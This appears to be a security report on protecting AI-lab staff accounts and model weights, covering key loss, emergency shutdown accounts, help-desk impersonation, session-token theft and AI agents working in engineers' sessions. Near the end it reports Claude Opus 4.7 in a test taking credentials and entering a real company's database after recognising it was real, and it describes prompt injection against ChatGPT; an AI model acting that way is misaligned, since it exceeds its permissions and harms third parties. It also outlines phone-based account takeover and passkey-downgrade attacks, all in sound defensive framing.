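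Checking identities at IAL3 closes this gap. But the company has to collect the biometric sample at the start and store it safely for years, and some employees will object. A company that doesn't want to hold biometric data can set its own stricter rule, since NIST's lists are minimums. For accounts that can read weights, release models or loosen safeguards, the company should refuse all recovery codes. If both keys are gone, the owner should repeat the first-issue procedure in person, with approval from two security staff.

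Signing in with a spare key doesn't count as recovery under these rules. NIST recommends having at least two separate ways to sign in, so that people need recovery less often.

Saxe also lists offering no recovery as an option for some high-security services, though not for most. This is less drastic for staff than for customers, because an engineer's account usually contains nothing irreplaceable. The company can close the account and enrol the engineer again as if newly hired. Keys that decrypt data are an exception, such as the keys to encrypted weights that RAND makes unrecoverable at SL5.

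### When someone loses a key

The procedure should be short enough to follow from memory.

1. **Report the loss.** The owner phones a staffed number or signs in with the spare. Temoshok and colleagues require only one factor for this report, such as a password. A low bar is reasonable because the report can only remove access. A prankster could lock somebody out for an hour, but couldn't get in.
2. **Suspend the key, then revoke it.** NIST tells services to assume that somebody has stolen a lost key, and to treat damaged keys as compromised too. They should set a time limit for acting. For weight custodians, the limit should be minutes from the report, at any hour.
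3. **End every open session.** Revoking a key doesn't cancel the session tokens that it has already produced, which may last up to 12 hours at AAL3. The order matters here. If the company ended the sessions first, a thief with the key and its PIN could simply start another.
4. **Replace the key.** The owner signs in with the spare, registers a new key and returns the spare to storage. An administrator then compares the account's keys with the company's list, in case a thief added one before the report.

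Lost keys often turn up. NIST allows a service to reactivate a suspended key after its owner signs in with another valid one, which is fine for most staff. A custodian of model weights should instead destroy a key that has been missing, because someone could have cloned it in the meantime if it has the Infineon flaw or a similar one.

In a book on secure systems, Google engineers warn against revocation mechanisms that staff use only in emergencies, since these are the least likely to work when needed. They prefer to use the same process for everyday and emergency revocations. They also warn against exempting some accounts, such as those of senior employees, from revocation, because a thief who takes over one could make the whole revocation system ineffective. A company can test its procedure by reporting a spare key as lost and timing how long the key and all its sessions take to stop working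 on every internal system.

### Emergency accounts for stopping a model

All of these procedures assume that the sign-in system works. On 18 November 2025 a faulty configuration change disrupted Cloudflare's network for about two hours and ten minutes, and another caused a shorter outage on 5 December. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that in both cases the company's own security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed for the repair. Some internal systems also depended on others that had failed. In November, customers without an open session couldn't log in to the dashboard to change their settings, because its login page relied on a bot check that was down.

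An AI company could face the same situation while a model is misbehaving. The operators might have working security keys but be unable to log in because the identity provider, or their network connection to it, is down. An emergency account gives them another way to stop the model.

Microsoft recommends that companies using Entra keep at least two emergency accounts, with credentials in fireproof safes at separate locations and phishing-resistant sign-in, preferably with a passkey. The accounts should not depend on another identity provider. Their roles should be permanently active, because otherwise a company can end up with every administrator needing approval and nobody able to give it.

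Microsoft's accounts have full control of the organisation's directory, since their purpose is to repair it. An operator who has to stop a model needs far less. A separate account for that purpose could work as follows:

1. The company registers two security keys to the account, seals them and puts them in safes at different sites.
2. One group of staff can open the safes and another group knows the PINs, so that using a key takes two people.
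3. The system that controls the models stores the public keys itself and verifies signatures without contacting the identity provider. Because passkeys are tied to a domain, staff register these keys on the emergency sign-in page, which has its own address.
4. The account can stop a model, return it to an earlier approved version or tighten a safeguard. It can't read weights or release anything new.
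5. Every sign-in sends an alert to the security team through a channel that doesn't run on the same infrastructure.
6. After each use, other staff review the logs, change the PIN and reseal the key.

The two-person rule could delay a shutdown. If each group has one person on call, and each can be reached 95% of the time, both are available only about 90% of the time. With three people on call in each group, at least one from each is available more than 99.9% of the time. Both figures assume that one person's absence doesn't make another's more likely. If even a few minutes' delay could be dangerous, the company might let one person stop a model but require two for a rollback, so that a thief with one person's credentials could cause an outage but not choose which model runs.

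Microsoft's advice on emergency accounts is in tension with Google's warning about special accounts. Microsoft tells companies to exempt emergency accounts from access rules that could block them, including rules that require an approved device. That makes sense in an outage but removes checks that would stop a thief, so Microsoft requires designated secure workstations and alerts on every use. The exemption should never extend to revocation, because the company must be able to cancel a missing sealed key as quickly as any other.

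Microsoft also wants emergency accounts to use a different sign-in method from normal administrator accounts. This is awkward for a company whose administrators already use security keys. It could use smart cards with certificates, the other method that Microsoft accepts, but certificates usually expire, and emergency credentials must not expire. Security keys from another manufacturer are a reasonable compromise. If the company had to revoke all its administrators' usual keys because of a flaw in that model's chip, the sealed keys would still work.

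Google's engineers call short-lived credentials a time bomb in an outage because responders lose access if their credentials expire before it ends. They accept a longer lifetime for emergency credentials, despite the extra risk, and say that these credentials can't come from single sign-on unless the company has a version with very few dependencies. Google's older *Emergency Response* describes a bad configuration change that took down many internal applications. Some on-call engineers thought the corporate network had failed and moved to secure rooms with backup access to the production systems.

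### Rehearsals

Emergency access is useless if the people on call can't operate it. Google's engineers observe that confusion under stress can prevent people from using working emergency tools, and recommend keeping emergency procedures as close to normal ones as possible.

Microsoft recommends an emergency account drill at least every 90 days and after any relevant change in staff. The drill should confirm that the account can sign in and perform its task, that the list of authorised people is current, that nobody has attached a personal phone to the account, and that the alert arrives. The company should also change a safe's combination whenever someone who knows it leaves.

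By May 2026, Cloudflare had built backup authorisation for 18 key services. Its previous emergency routes were open to only a handful of people and covered few tools. After exercises with small teams, it held a drill on 7 April 2026 with more than 200 staff. Cloudflare's account gives no failure rates or response times, so it is better evidence that a large drill is practical than that the new routes work. Opening emergency access to more people also gives attackers more people to target, so it is easier to justify for tools that diagnose a fault than for tools that could change a model.

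For an AI company, the most useful rehearsal is to stop a test model while the identity provider is deliberately made unreachable. The on-call team should get only the notice that safety requires, and an observer should time each step from the first alert until the model stops. The company should repeat the exercise with one safe inaccessible and one key holder absent. If the team succeeds only because somebody still had a session open from that morning, the company should end all sessions and run the exercise again.

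## Handling recovery through help desks, managers and identity checks

When an engineer has no working key left, somebody has to decide whether the person asking for a new one is that engineer. At many companies, an IT help desk makes this decision, often over the phone.

Anyone who can reset an account has as much power as its owner, because they can attach their own key and sign in. If 50 people have direct access to model weights, the maximum that RAND suggests at SL3, and any of 40 help-desk agents can replace those people's keys, then in effect 90 people can reach the weights.

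An outsider has to deceive only one help-desk agent to recover someone else's account. If each agent has a 5% chance of believing a false story and the attacker tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the company freezes recovery for that account after three refusals, the chance falls to 14%. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes the calls are independent. The help desk should record the requests it refuses as well as those it grants, so that it can enforce such a limit across agents.

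Help desks also have to work quickly. Microsoft estimates that 1% to 3% of users need account recovery each month, which would mean 50 to 150 requests a month at a company with 5,000 staff. Agents can't know all these people, so they ask for facts the company has on file, such as an employee number, a manager's name or a date of birth. Attackers can find many of the job details on staff lists and networking sites, and much of the rest in stolen databases.

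### MGM Resorts and the Co-op

In September 2023, attackers broke into the casino company MGM Resorts. The best-known account comes from VX-Underground, a group that collects malware. Good Morning America (2023) quoted the group's claim that the attackers simply found an employee on LinkedIn, phoned the help desk and got in after a 10-minute conversation. The authorities had not confirmed the claim.

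Okta, MGM's identity provider, gave firmer evidence. Its security chief, David Bradbury, said that five Okta clients, including MGM and its rival Caesars, had fallen victim to two hacking groups since August, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. Okta also confirmed that the attackers had tricked victims' help desks into giving them access, according to Computer Weekly. It had warned customers about such calls in late August, The Stack notes. The attackers said they used ransomware on 11 September on about 100 of the servers that ran MGM's virtual machines. MGM put the cost at $100 million, according to Fox Business' *MGM Resorts racks up $100M cost from cyberattack* (2023).

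The evidence about the Co-op, a British retailer, is better because Rob Elsey, its chief digital information officer, described the attack to Parliament. He said in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that the attackers had impersonated a colleague, answered several security questions and got the colleague's account reset. They began to misuse it about an hour later.

The Co-op's systems detected the misuse within minutes, and its staff spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts. The attackers still copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth. The company prevented them from deploying ransomware, but it had to rebuild about 40 key systems and took around two weeks to restore service. Its leadership had rehearsed this scenario, and the company had paid outside teams to simulate attacks. Elsey thought the rehearsals helped with the response, but they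 didn't stop the reset. A company should also have testers phone its help desk and try to get a reset.

The case shows that security questions can fail at a company with good monitoring. Elsey didn't say how the employee normally signed in, so it's unclear whether the callers got around a security key.

Breaches like these also make later impersonation easier. MGM Resorts' *Notice of Data Breach* (2023) lists customers' names, phone numbers, addresses, dates of birth and driving licence numbers among the stolen data. If one of those customers is an AI engineer, an impersonator could keep using their date of birth, because it can't be changed.

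Microsoft plans to remove security questions from Entra's self-service password reset. Its *World Passkey Day* (May 2026) gives the date as January 2027, but Infosecurity Magazine gives March 2027. The change won't stop a help-desk agent from asking the same questions over the phone.

### How the callers prepare

Scattered Spider, one of the two groups that Bradbury named, specialises in large companies and their contracted help desks. The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), a joint advisory with agencies in the US, Canada, Australia and the UK, describes the group's methods. The July 2025 update sets out roughly this sequence:

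1. The attackers search business websites and social media to find out what an employee does.
2. They collect personal data from leaks, commercial services and public sources.
3. They phone the help desk to learn what a password reset requires.
4. They phone employees and help desks again to obtain any details they still lack.
5. They call as the employee and ask the help desk to reset the password, move the second factor to a device they control, or both.

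A security key wouldn't prevent step 5 if the help desk were willing to replace it. But steps 3 and 4 give the company a chance to notice the attack. If the help desk gets several calls about the reset procedure and none ends in a reset, it should warn the security team. Help desk staff shouldn't explain the checks to callers in advance.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that voice phishing (phishing by phone) was the way in for 11% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 where it could identify an entry route. Only software exploits were more common, at 32%. Email phishing accounted for 6%, down from 14% in 2024 and 22% in 2022.

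The 11% includes calls to ordinary employees as well as to help desks, so help-desk resets must account for a smaller share. In one large campaign, callers persuaded employees to authorise a malicious version of a business application. Mandiant also refined its phishing categories for 2025, which may explain part of the change from earlier years. Its figures cover only its own investigations. They show that calls are a common way into companies, but they don't measure how often help desks grant false requests.

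### What changes at an AI company

There seems to be no published case of attackers entering an AI company through account recovery. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI* describes a well-documented intrusion from July 2026, in which security researchers used stolen sign-in tokens to reach an OpenAI employee's account without resetting anything. The lack of a published case is only weak reassurance, because companies often don't publish how an attacker got in.

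Account recovery is in some ways easier to secure at an AI company than at a retailer or a casino, because few staff can reach model weights. The security team can meet all of them and should rarely have to recover their accounts. The company can therefore move these accounts from the general help desk to a small group of security staff with the same vetting as the weight custodians.

AI developers may face more patient attackers than the Co-op did. The Co-op's attackers gave themselves away within minutes by trying things the network didn't allow, but a spy in a researcher's account could spend weeks doing what the researcher normally does. AI researchers also publish papers under their own names and give recorded talks, so an attacker can learn whom to impersonate and what they sound like.

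High-tech companies were the largest group in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, at 17%. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Okta has found that organisations that serious attackers often target almost always use phishing-resistant sign-in, and that attackers are increasingly going after enrolment and recovery. AI companies should probably expect similar attacks on enrolment and recovery as they introduce security keys.

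### Stronger checks and how they fail

The cheapest improvement is a callback, in which the help desk agent hangs up and phones the number the company recorded when it hired the employee. This stops a caller who has only personal data, but not one who controls the employee's phone number. Scattered Spider has persuaded mobile operators to move victims' numbers to its own SIM cards, according to the FBI. An attacker could also get the help desk to change the recorded number beforehand, or phone the real employee first, pose as the help desk and tell them to say yes on the next call.

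A company can close some of these gaps by refusing to call back on recently changed numbers. The help desk agent should also ask what the employee has requested, without suggesting the answer. An employee who has lost nothing is more likely to expose the fraud when asked this way than when asked to confirm a reset.

A manager may know things the help desk doesn't, such as whether the employee is travelling. But an attacker who knows the reporting line can impersonate the manager, and a real manager may approve a request between meetings without speaking to anyone. The help desk should contact the manager through the company directory, never through contact details the caller provides. The manager should speak to the employee and then sign the approval with their own device-bound key.

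Managers shouldn't be able to approve a reset alone, since each could then get into any account on their team. Mandiant found evidence of criminals bribing employees and contractors for their corporate credentials, and a manager with this power would be more valuable to bribe.

Video calls used to be a good way to check identity because faking a live face was difficult. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with what the city's police said were deepfakes of senior colleagues. The attacker in the Retool breach had used a cloned voice in 2023. Both attacks deceived an employee rather than a help desk, and the two cases don't show how common the technique is.

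Mandiant reports that attackers use language models to write more personal and persuasive approaches, but it doesn't consider AI the direct cause of breaches in 2025 and blames most successful intrusions on human and systemic failures. The Co-op case fits this, since callers who can answer the security questions don't need a cloned voice. If companies replace the questions with video calls, attackers will have more reason to fake faces. A familiar face on a screen shouldn't be enough to approve a new key for a weight custodian, though it can reasonably support a request for low-risk access.

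For a stronger check, the employee photographs a passport or driving licence and then records their face, and software compares the two. An attacker could still forge the document and generate a matching face, perhaps by feeding video straight into the app instead of using the camera. Even a perfect check establishes only who the person is, so the company must also confirm that this person owns the account.

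Appearing in person is the hardest check for an attacker to pass. The attacker must send someone who resembles the employee and will risk arrest, which excludes most attackers who work by phone from another country. A good forged ID could still deceive a guard who has never met the employee, so the company should compare the visitor and their ID with the photograph and document details it recorded when it hired the employee.

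If the company hired someone under a false identity, repeating the identity check during recovery will only confirm that false identity. Malicious insiders were behind 6% of the intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 figures, and most of them were North Korean IT workers, who typically get jobs under false names.

### Microsoft Entra's automated recovery

In May 2026, Microsoft made account recovery generally available in Entra for users who have lost every way to sign in. The process, which Microsoft describes in its documentation, replaces the help-desk agent with an outside company that verifies identities:

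1. The user enters their account name at sign-in and reports that they can't get in.
2. Entra sends them to the identity-check supplier that their company has chosen.
3. The supplier examines a government identity document and checks that a live person is present.
4. The user receives a signed digital credential in Microsoft's phone app and presents it to Entra.
5. Entra checks the credential and compares the name in it with the name on the account.
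6. The user receives a Temporary Access Pass, the short-lived code that new employees also use, and registers new sign-in methods.

This is a clear improvement on security questions for most staff. An attacker now needs more than a list of birth dates, and an agent can't skip a step to be helpful. But step 5 is weak in the default settings. The face check compares the user with the photograph on their document, not with one from the employer, and Entra then compares only the first and last names.

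If one adult in 100,000 shares an engineer's first and last names, 500 people in a country with 50 million adults could have a genuine document with the right name. Entra may block recovery if two users at the same company share a name, but this doesn't help against a namesake outside the company. A "relaxed" setting accepts even more people. In Microsoft's example, an account in the name of Maria Garcia matches a passport in the name of Maria Elena Garcia Lopez.

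The default also lets anyone who can edit names in the company directory pass the identity check as an engineer. They could change the engineer's name to their own, pass the check with their own passport and then change the name back.

Companies can fix much of this with an extension that compares more details from the identity document with their staff records. Microsoft recommends considering one for sensitive users because matching names alone may not be enough for high-risk accounts. Checking the document number against the hiring record would exclude other people with the same name, but the company would have to update that record whenever an employee renewed their passport.

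The company also depends heavily on the supplier. If the supplier accepts a forged passport, Entra receives a valid credential and can't check the document itself. If the supplier rejects a genuine one, the company has to resolve the problem with the supplier's support team. Each supplier decides how long to keep identity data. Companies can only use a supplier that Microsoft has approved. At launch there were five: 1Kosmos, CLEAR1, Au10tix, IDEMIA and TrueCredential.

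The pass in step 6 is a code that an attacker could phish. Microsoft's community site promotes the process as having no such code, which is true of the identity check but not of the pass. A caller posing as IT support could talk an employee through a genuine recovery and ask them to read out the pass. The company can reduce this risk by accepting new keys only from managed devices.

Microsoft doesn't recommend automated recovery for everyone. It suggests that accounts such as a chief executive's or finance controller's may need recovery in person or a remote process with human review. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to people who can copy model weights. A company should exclude these custodians from the groups that can use automated recovery, and protect the administrators who control those groups as carefully as the custodians.

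### An engineer loses both keys abroad

Suppose an engineer from San Francisco is at a conference in Lisbon. She has one account for office work and research and another for accessing model weights. She packed both of her security keys, although she should have left the spare in a safe. A thief steals the bag containing both keys, her laptop and her phone, but she still has her passport. The company's nearest office is in London, which is in the same time zone as Lisbon.

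| Time | What happens | Who approves | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 18:00 | She phones the security team from her hotel. The officer on call suspends all keys on both accounts, ends every session and locks the stolen devices | Nobody, because this only removes access | None |
| Monday, 18:20 | The officer alerts her manager and the rest of the security team, and sends notices to every address on file for her | Nobody | None |
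| Monday, 21:00 | She buys a phone, passes a document and face check, and speaks to her manager by video. The company compares her document with its hiring record | Her manager and the officer | Calendar, travel bookings and new messages |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | Two security staff in London check her face and passport against the hiring record. They give her a managed laptop and two new security keys | Both security staff | Ordinary research |
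| Wednesday, 11:00 | The security team finishes reviewing what happened on both accounts between the theft and the suspension | The head of weight security and one other person | Weight access, with the usual second approval for each sensitive action |

The officer doesn't call her back on Monday because the thief may have her phone. The officer can still reach the manager through the directory, and it is mid-morning in San Francisco. The manager can confirm that she is in Lisbon, but an attacker could learn that from the conference programme, so the confirmation counts only towards low-risk access.

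The caller on Monday could also be an impostor. The real engineer would then still have her phone, receive the notice within minutes, and find that her keys no longer worked. Once two people claim to be the same engineer, the officer should stop the recovery and restore no one's access until security staff have met one of them in person.

On Monday evening she gets new messages but no old messages or shared files. The FBI reports that Scattered Spider searches email and chat for discussions of its own intrusions and often joins the calls where staff plan their response. The security team should therefore discuss her case on a channel that her office account can't reach. Her office account also shouldn't be able to approve colleagues' requests, add a key to the weight account or receive any code that helps recover the weight account.

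Two security staff give her the new keys in person, so the company can waive the usual waiting period. She still can't access the model weights until the review is finished, because the thief may have wanted the keys rather than the laptop. If the thief knew a key's PIN, they could have used that key before she reported the loss.

The log should let somebody who wasn't involved reconstruct the whole case. It should record:

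- the time of each call and the number it came from;
- the keys suspended and the sessions ended;
- the result of every identity check, including failures;
- the name of each approver and the evidence they saw;
- the serial numbers of the new keys;
- the time when each kind of access returned.

The recovery log doesn't need a copy of the person's passport, which would give attackers one more thing to steal. The people who approve recoveries shouldn't be able to edit the log.

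### When the work is urgent

Restoring access in stages avoids much of the disruption a company might expect from keeping an engineer away from the weights for almost two days during a training run. In the example, she can contact her team after three hours and return to ordinary research the next afternoon. A colleague who already has weight access can do the work that she can't, with her advice if necessary. If the operators have to stop a model at once, they can use the emergency account.

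The delay should also be rare, since a group of 50 custodians can expect to go years without a lockout. If one person's absence for two days would halt an important run, the run would also halt whenever that person fell ill. A faster reset won't solve that problem, so the company should train and authorise a second person.

The objection is stronger for staff who live far from any office. The company could send two security staff to them with new keys, which might cost several thousand dollars and take most of a week. It could also arrange in advance for vetted staff at a partner's site to do the check, but those staff would then need the same protection as the company's own approvers.

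Senior staff may still ask for an exception, and a good impostor would pose as an executive with an urgent deadline. The company should decide before any emergency that nobody, including the chief executive, can waive the in-person check for access to model weights. A help desk agent can then refuse such a call by citing the rule, without having to judge whether the voice is real.

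## Closing the routes that avoid the key

A security key protects sign-in. After that, the engineer's computer uses other credentials, and an attacker who copies one of them may never need the key or a replacement for it.

### An engineer's morning

Suppose an engineer with access to model weights starts work just before nine.

| Time | What the engineer does | New credential | Can malware copy it? |
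|---|---|---|---|
| 08:55 | Signs in to the identity provider with a security key, a PIN and a touch | None; the private key stays in the security key | No |
| 08:56 | Opens internal tools in the browser | Session tokens, stored as cookies | Yes |
| 09:05 | Logs in from the command line | An access token in a file, often with a longer-lived token that renews it | Yes |
| 09:10 | Connects to the training cluster by SSH, a program for controlling remote computers | An SSH key | Yes, if the key is an ordinary file |
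| 09:30 | Starts a test of a new model that will run overnight | An API key or a token for the job's own account | Yes |

A cookie is a small piece of data that the browser sends back to a website with every request. Command-line tools usually open a browser page for sign-in, so the security key protects that step too, unless the tool uses the kind of typed code that Microsoft found callers exploiting. But in this set-up the engineer doesn't have to touch the key again after 08:56, so the overnight job is still reading data at 3 a.m., when the key is at the engineer's home.

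### Older sign-in methods

Many companies add security keys to their accounts without removing the methods that staff used before. In 2025, researchers at the security company Proofpoint showed how an attacker can steer someone with a passkey back to one of those methods. An article in The Hacker News, which promotes the sign-in company Beyond Identity, describes their attack on Microsoft's Entra ID:

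1. The victim opens a fake page that relays traffic to the real sign-in page.
2. The attacker's server tells Entra that the victim is using a browser without passkey support, such as Safari on Windows.
3. Entra turns off the passkey option, and the page guides the victim to a weaker method, such as a code by text message.
4. The server captures what the victim types, along with the session cookie that Entra issues. The attacker loads the cookie into their own browser.

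The origin check that normally defeats a fake page never takes place, because nobody asks the passkey for a signature.

This attack would work equally well on someone with a hardware key and a texted code as a fallback. It is therefore better evidence for removing fallbacks than for rejecting synced passkeys, which is what the article uses it to argue for. The article also recommends eliminating text messages, voice calls, code-generating apps, email links and push approvals. That advice benefits a company that sells a replacement for them, but it is also correct for accounts with access to weights.

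The identity provider's policy should require phishing-resistant sign-in for every high-risk account, because deleting a phone number isn't enough if the owner can add it back. Under that policy, a victim of the downgrade sees an error message instead of a request for a code. The policy also has to cover old programs that send only a password, such as some mail clients. The security team can test it by signing in to a trial account from an unsupported browser and checking which sign-in methods the page offers.

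Removing fallbacks will lock out anyone who works on a device that can't use a security key. The company has a few dozen weight custodians, so it can replace those devices. It should also issue spare keys before it removes any fallback.

Browser extensions can also interfere with sign-in. Chrome lets an extension with a particular permission intercept requests to create or use a passkey and answer them itself, a feature meant for remote desktops. The Hacker News reported that researchers at the security company SquareX showed that a compromised browser could force users back to passwords or start a new passkey registration. Companies can prevent most of this by allowing only approved extensions on managed laptops.

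### Stolen session tokens

Criminals already have good tools for stealing cookies. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) describe malware such as LummaC2, which copies the cookies already in the browser or waits for the user to sign in to more accounts. The malware sends the cookies to the attacker, who may use or sell the access. Ackerman and colleagues, who work on the problem at Google, conclude that software alone cannot reliably prevent this theft on any operating system, because malware can read the files and memory where browsers keep cookies.

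Shorter sessions reduce the damage from a stolen token. A token stolen at a random moment in a 12-hour session, the maximum at AAL3, will work for another six hours on average. A 1 TB model takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes to download at 1 gigabit per second, so the thief would usually have time to copy all of it if nothing else limited the download. With a token that lasts 10 minutes, the average falls to five minutes, enough to copy 37.5 GB. But people are unlikely to use a security key every 10 minutes just to keep a browser tab open.

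Google's Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) shorten the life of the cookie without asking the user to do anything:

1. The engineer signs in as usual.
2. Chrome creates a new key pair in the laptop's security chip and sends the public key to the service.
3. The service stores the public key with the session and issues a cookie that lasts, for example, 10 minutes.
4. When the cookie expires, the service sends a challenge and Chrome signs it with the private key.
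5. The service checks the signature and issues the next cookie.

A thief who copies the cookie to another computer can use it only until it expires, because that computer can't produce the signature in step 4. Each session has its own key, so websites can't use the keys to track people.

DBSC doesn't stop malware that stays on the laptop, because the malware can send requests from there and Chrome will keep renewing the session. It also doesn't help against Proofpoint's downgrade attack, because the attacker controls the connection to the real site during sign-in and can supply a key from their own machine if the service asks for one. Google is working on ways to protect the start of a session by binding the session to a key that the company already trusts, such as one on a security key.

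Single sign-on creates another gap, because the identity provider may bind its own session to the laptop while an internal tool still accepts an ordinary cookie. Google is developing a way to extend the binding to the tool, but for now a company has to check each tool separately.

Support is still limited. According to Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), Google turned the feature on by default in May for its own accounts in Chrome on Windows, and administrators can't turn it off. In April, Google planned to add macOS support in a later Chrome release. Other websites have to add two addresses, one for registering the key and one for renewing the cookie. Okta took part in the trials. Google's sources differ on the Chrome version, with Ackerman and colleagues giving 146 and Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available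 on Windows* giving 145. A company that sets a minimum browser version should choose 146.

Google says session theft fell significantly for the sessions it protected with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), but Ackerman and colleagues publish no figure. The mechanism is sound enough to justify using DBSC where it is available, though it doesn't justify relaxing other limits on access to model weights.

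### Tokens stolen from a server

Thieves can also take tokens from a server, without touching the engineer's laptop. Researchers from the security company Hacktron got into an OpenAI employee's account this way in July 2026. They had found a flaw in Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's discussion forum. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to write an attack that exploited it, but the attempt failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had a working attack, Mint reports. The researchers told CBS News (*AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*) that the break-in took less than 72 hours.

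The researchers found users' sign-in tokens on the forum's server, including some that belonged to OpenAI staff. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, through which the researchers could read files in a private code repository. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the reporters that the repository holds algorithmic secrets but probably not model weights.

The researchers used tokens that OpenAI had already issued, so it made no difference how carefully the employees had signed in. The more basic mistake was that a token for a public forum could open an employee's ChatGPT account. OpenAI narrowed what the forum's tokens could do and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. Other companies can check for the same problem by trying a token from their least important system on their most important ones.

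### Command-line tokens and SSH keys

Most access tokens work for whoever presents them. A company can instead issue a token that is valid only together with a private key on the engineer's computer. Under the DPoP standard, the token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key. With each request, the program sends a short signed statement that gives the request's address, type and time. The service checks that the key used to sign the statement matches the fingerprint. Another method, mutual TLS, uses the key and a certificate to set up the encrypted connection.

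Both methods work only if the program, the service that issues the token and the service that accepts it all support them, and many internal tools don't. They also achieve little if the private key is in a file next to the token. Malware can copy both, so the key should be in the laptop's security chip.

An SSH key in an ordinary file is often a bigger risk than a token, because it may never expire. It works until somebody removes the matching public key from every server, and companies lose track of old keys. There are two good replacements, which a company can use together.

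The simpler option to manage is a short-lived SSH certificate. The engineer signs in with the security key, and a company server signs a certificate that lets the engineer's SSH key log in under a specific name until, say, 5 p.m. The cluster accepts certificates signed by that server, so nobody has to maintain a list of keys on each machine. A thief who copies the SSH key and certificate loses access when the certificate expires.

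The other option is to keep the SSH key on the security key. OpenSSH, the most common SSH program, has supported this since 2020. The file on the laptop is then useless without the security key, which normally requires a touch for each new connection. Companies can also require a PIN.

Neither option closes a connection that is already open. OpenSSH doesn't normally disconnect users when their certificates expire, and it can run several sessions over one existing connection without another touch of the key. Malware on the laptop could use that connection for as long as it stays open. The cluster should therefore disconnect users after a fixed time, and the company's procedure for a lost key should end SSH connections as well as browser sessions.

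### Credentials that no person unlocks

An overnight job can't touch a security key, so it usually signs in with an API key, a long random string that a program sends with its requests, or through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If 50 weight custodians each run three jobs, and each job has its own API key, the company has 150 extra credentials that work without a touch. Some will probably end up in scripts, logs and shared folders.

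The Frontier Model Forum advises against static credentials and against treating a location on the company network as sufficient protection. It is better for the cluster to give each job a token when the job starts. The cluster has a record of which job it launched and who approved it, so the job doesn't need a stored secret. The token should give access only to the data the job needs and expire soon after the job ends.

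Anyone who can edit a job's code can use its access. If a job can read model weights, the company has to treat everyone who can edit that job as having weight access, and apply the same sign-in rules to them. A job that only measures a model's performance may not need to read the weights, since it can send questions to the running model.

Software from other companies often holds such credentials too, so that it can read a customer's data without anyone signing in. Darktrace's *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* describes how attackers used legitimate credentials for connected software to take business data on a large scale. Their requests looked like normal activity in Salesforce, a widely used sales database. Darktrace sells tools to detect such activity, but its point that real credentials make monitoring harder seems right. Companies should list every connected program, remove those that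 nobody uses and keep the rest away from research systems.

### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, Anthropic and Cathedral, a security start-up, gave different accounts of how far Cathedral's AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral was taking part in a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find flaws.

Cathedral's account comes from a draft report that the Washington Post reviewed. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents exploited flaws in other companies' business software and found routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in less than 12 hours. Inc. Russia, which also retells the Post's story, reports that Anthropic's staff discuss its advanced models in those Slack messages. Cathedral alerted Anthropic and the makers of the software.

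Anthropic confirmed that the researchers got into a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which contained business contacts and basic account records. It said that they hadn't reached users' conversations, source code or model weights, and that they had earlier spent several days trying to break into its own software and failed. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes Anthropic's statement that monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off the access the same day. Anthropic also disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed the repairs. There was no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

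Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it minimised its access to data, in line with industry practice. Both companies have commercial reasons for their versions, since Cathedral sells security services to the US government and Anthropic is preparing to go public. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, studied the findings and called them serious. Inc. Russia reports that he thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

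These accounts describe software flaws and mention no stolen password, key or token, so the case is not evidence for or against any kind of sign-in. But it shows that strict sign-in for employees doesn't protect every way into an AI company. Salaries, job offers and meeting transcripts would also help someone impersonate an employee to a help desk.

Information from a breach at one supplier can help attackers get into other companies' systems. Outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, after guessing its online address, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. They had learned how Anthropic names its models from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI. A company should assume that attackers know the addresses of its restricted models.

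### An AI agent in the engineer's session

Engineers increasingly hand work to AI agents that run commands, edit code and use internal tools. An agent on an engineer's laptop often has the engineer's permissions, so it can read the token file from 09:05 and use the SSH connection from 09:10. The cluster's logs will record its actions under the engineer's name.

An attacker can exploit an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or file that it will read. In the Hacktron case, the attackers instructed ChatGPT directly. It had access to the employee's code repository, and they told it to read files and propose a change to a document there.

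An agent can also misuse credentials without an attacker directing it. Government Technology reports on tests in which a misconfiguration gave Anthropic's models an internet connection, although the models had been told they had none. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company, but a real one had the same name. In four runs, the model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data. It continued after recognising that the system was real. This was a hacking test, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent would do this during ordinary programming. But it shows that a company can't rely on an agent not to use credentials it finds.

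Each agent should have its own account, with only the permissions its task needs and a token that expires when the task ends. It should run in a separate environment that doesn't contain the engineer's tokens or SSH connections. The company can then tell from the logs which actions were the agent's, and can cut off the agent without locking out the engineer. Some tasks will take longer because the agent has to stop and ask for access that the engineer already has.

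### What a fresh tap proves

For actions that could do serious harm, the service can require a new signature from the security key, even if the engineer signed in a few minutes earlier. An agent or a thief with a stolen token can't touch the device. The service can also tie the signature to one action by building WebAuthn's challenge from a description of that action:

challenge = SHA-256(action ‖ random number)

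Nobody can then reuse the signature to approve something else. The service can keep it as evidence of which key approved which request.

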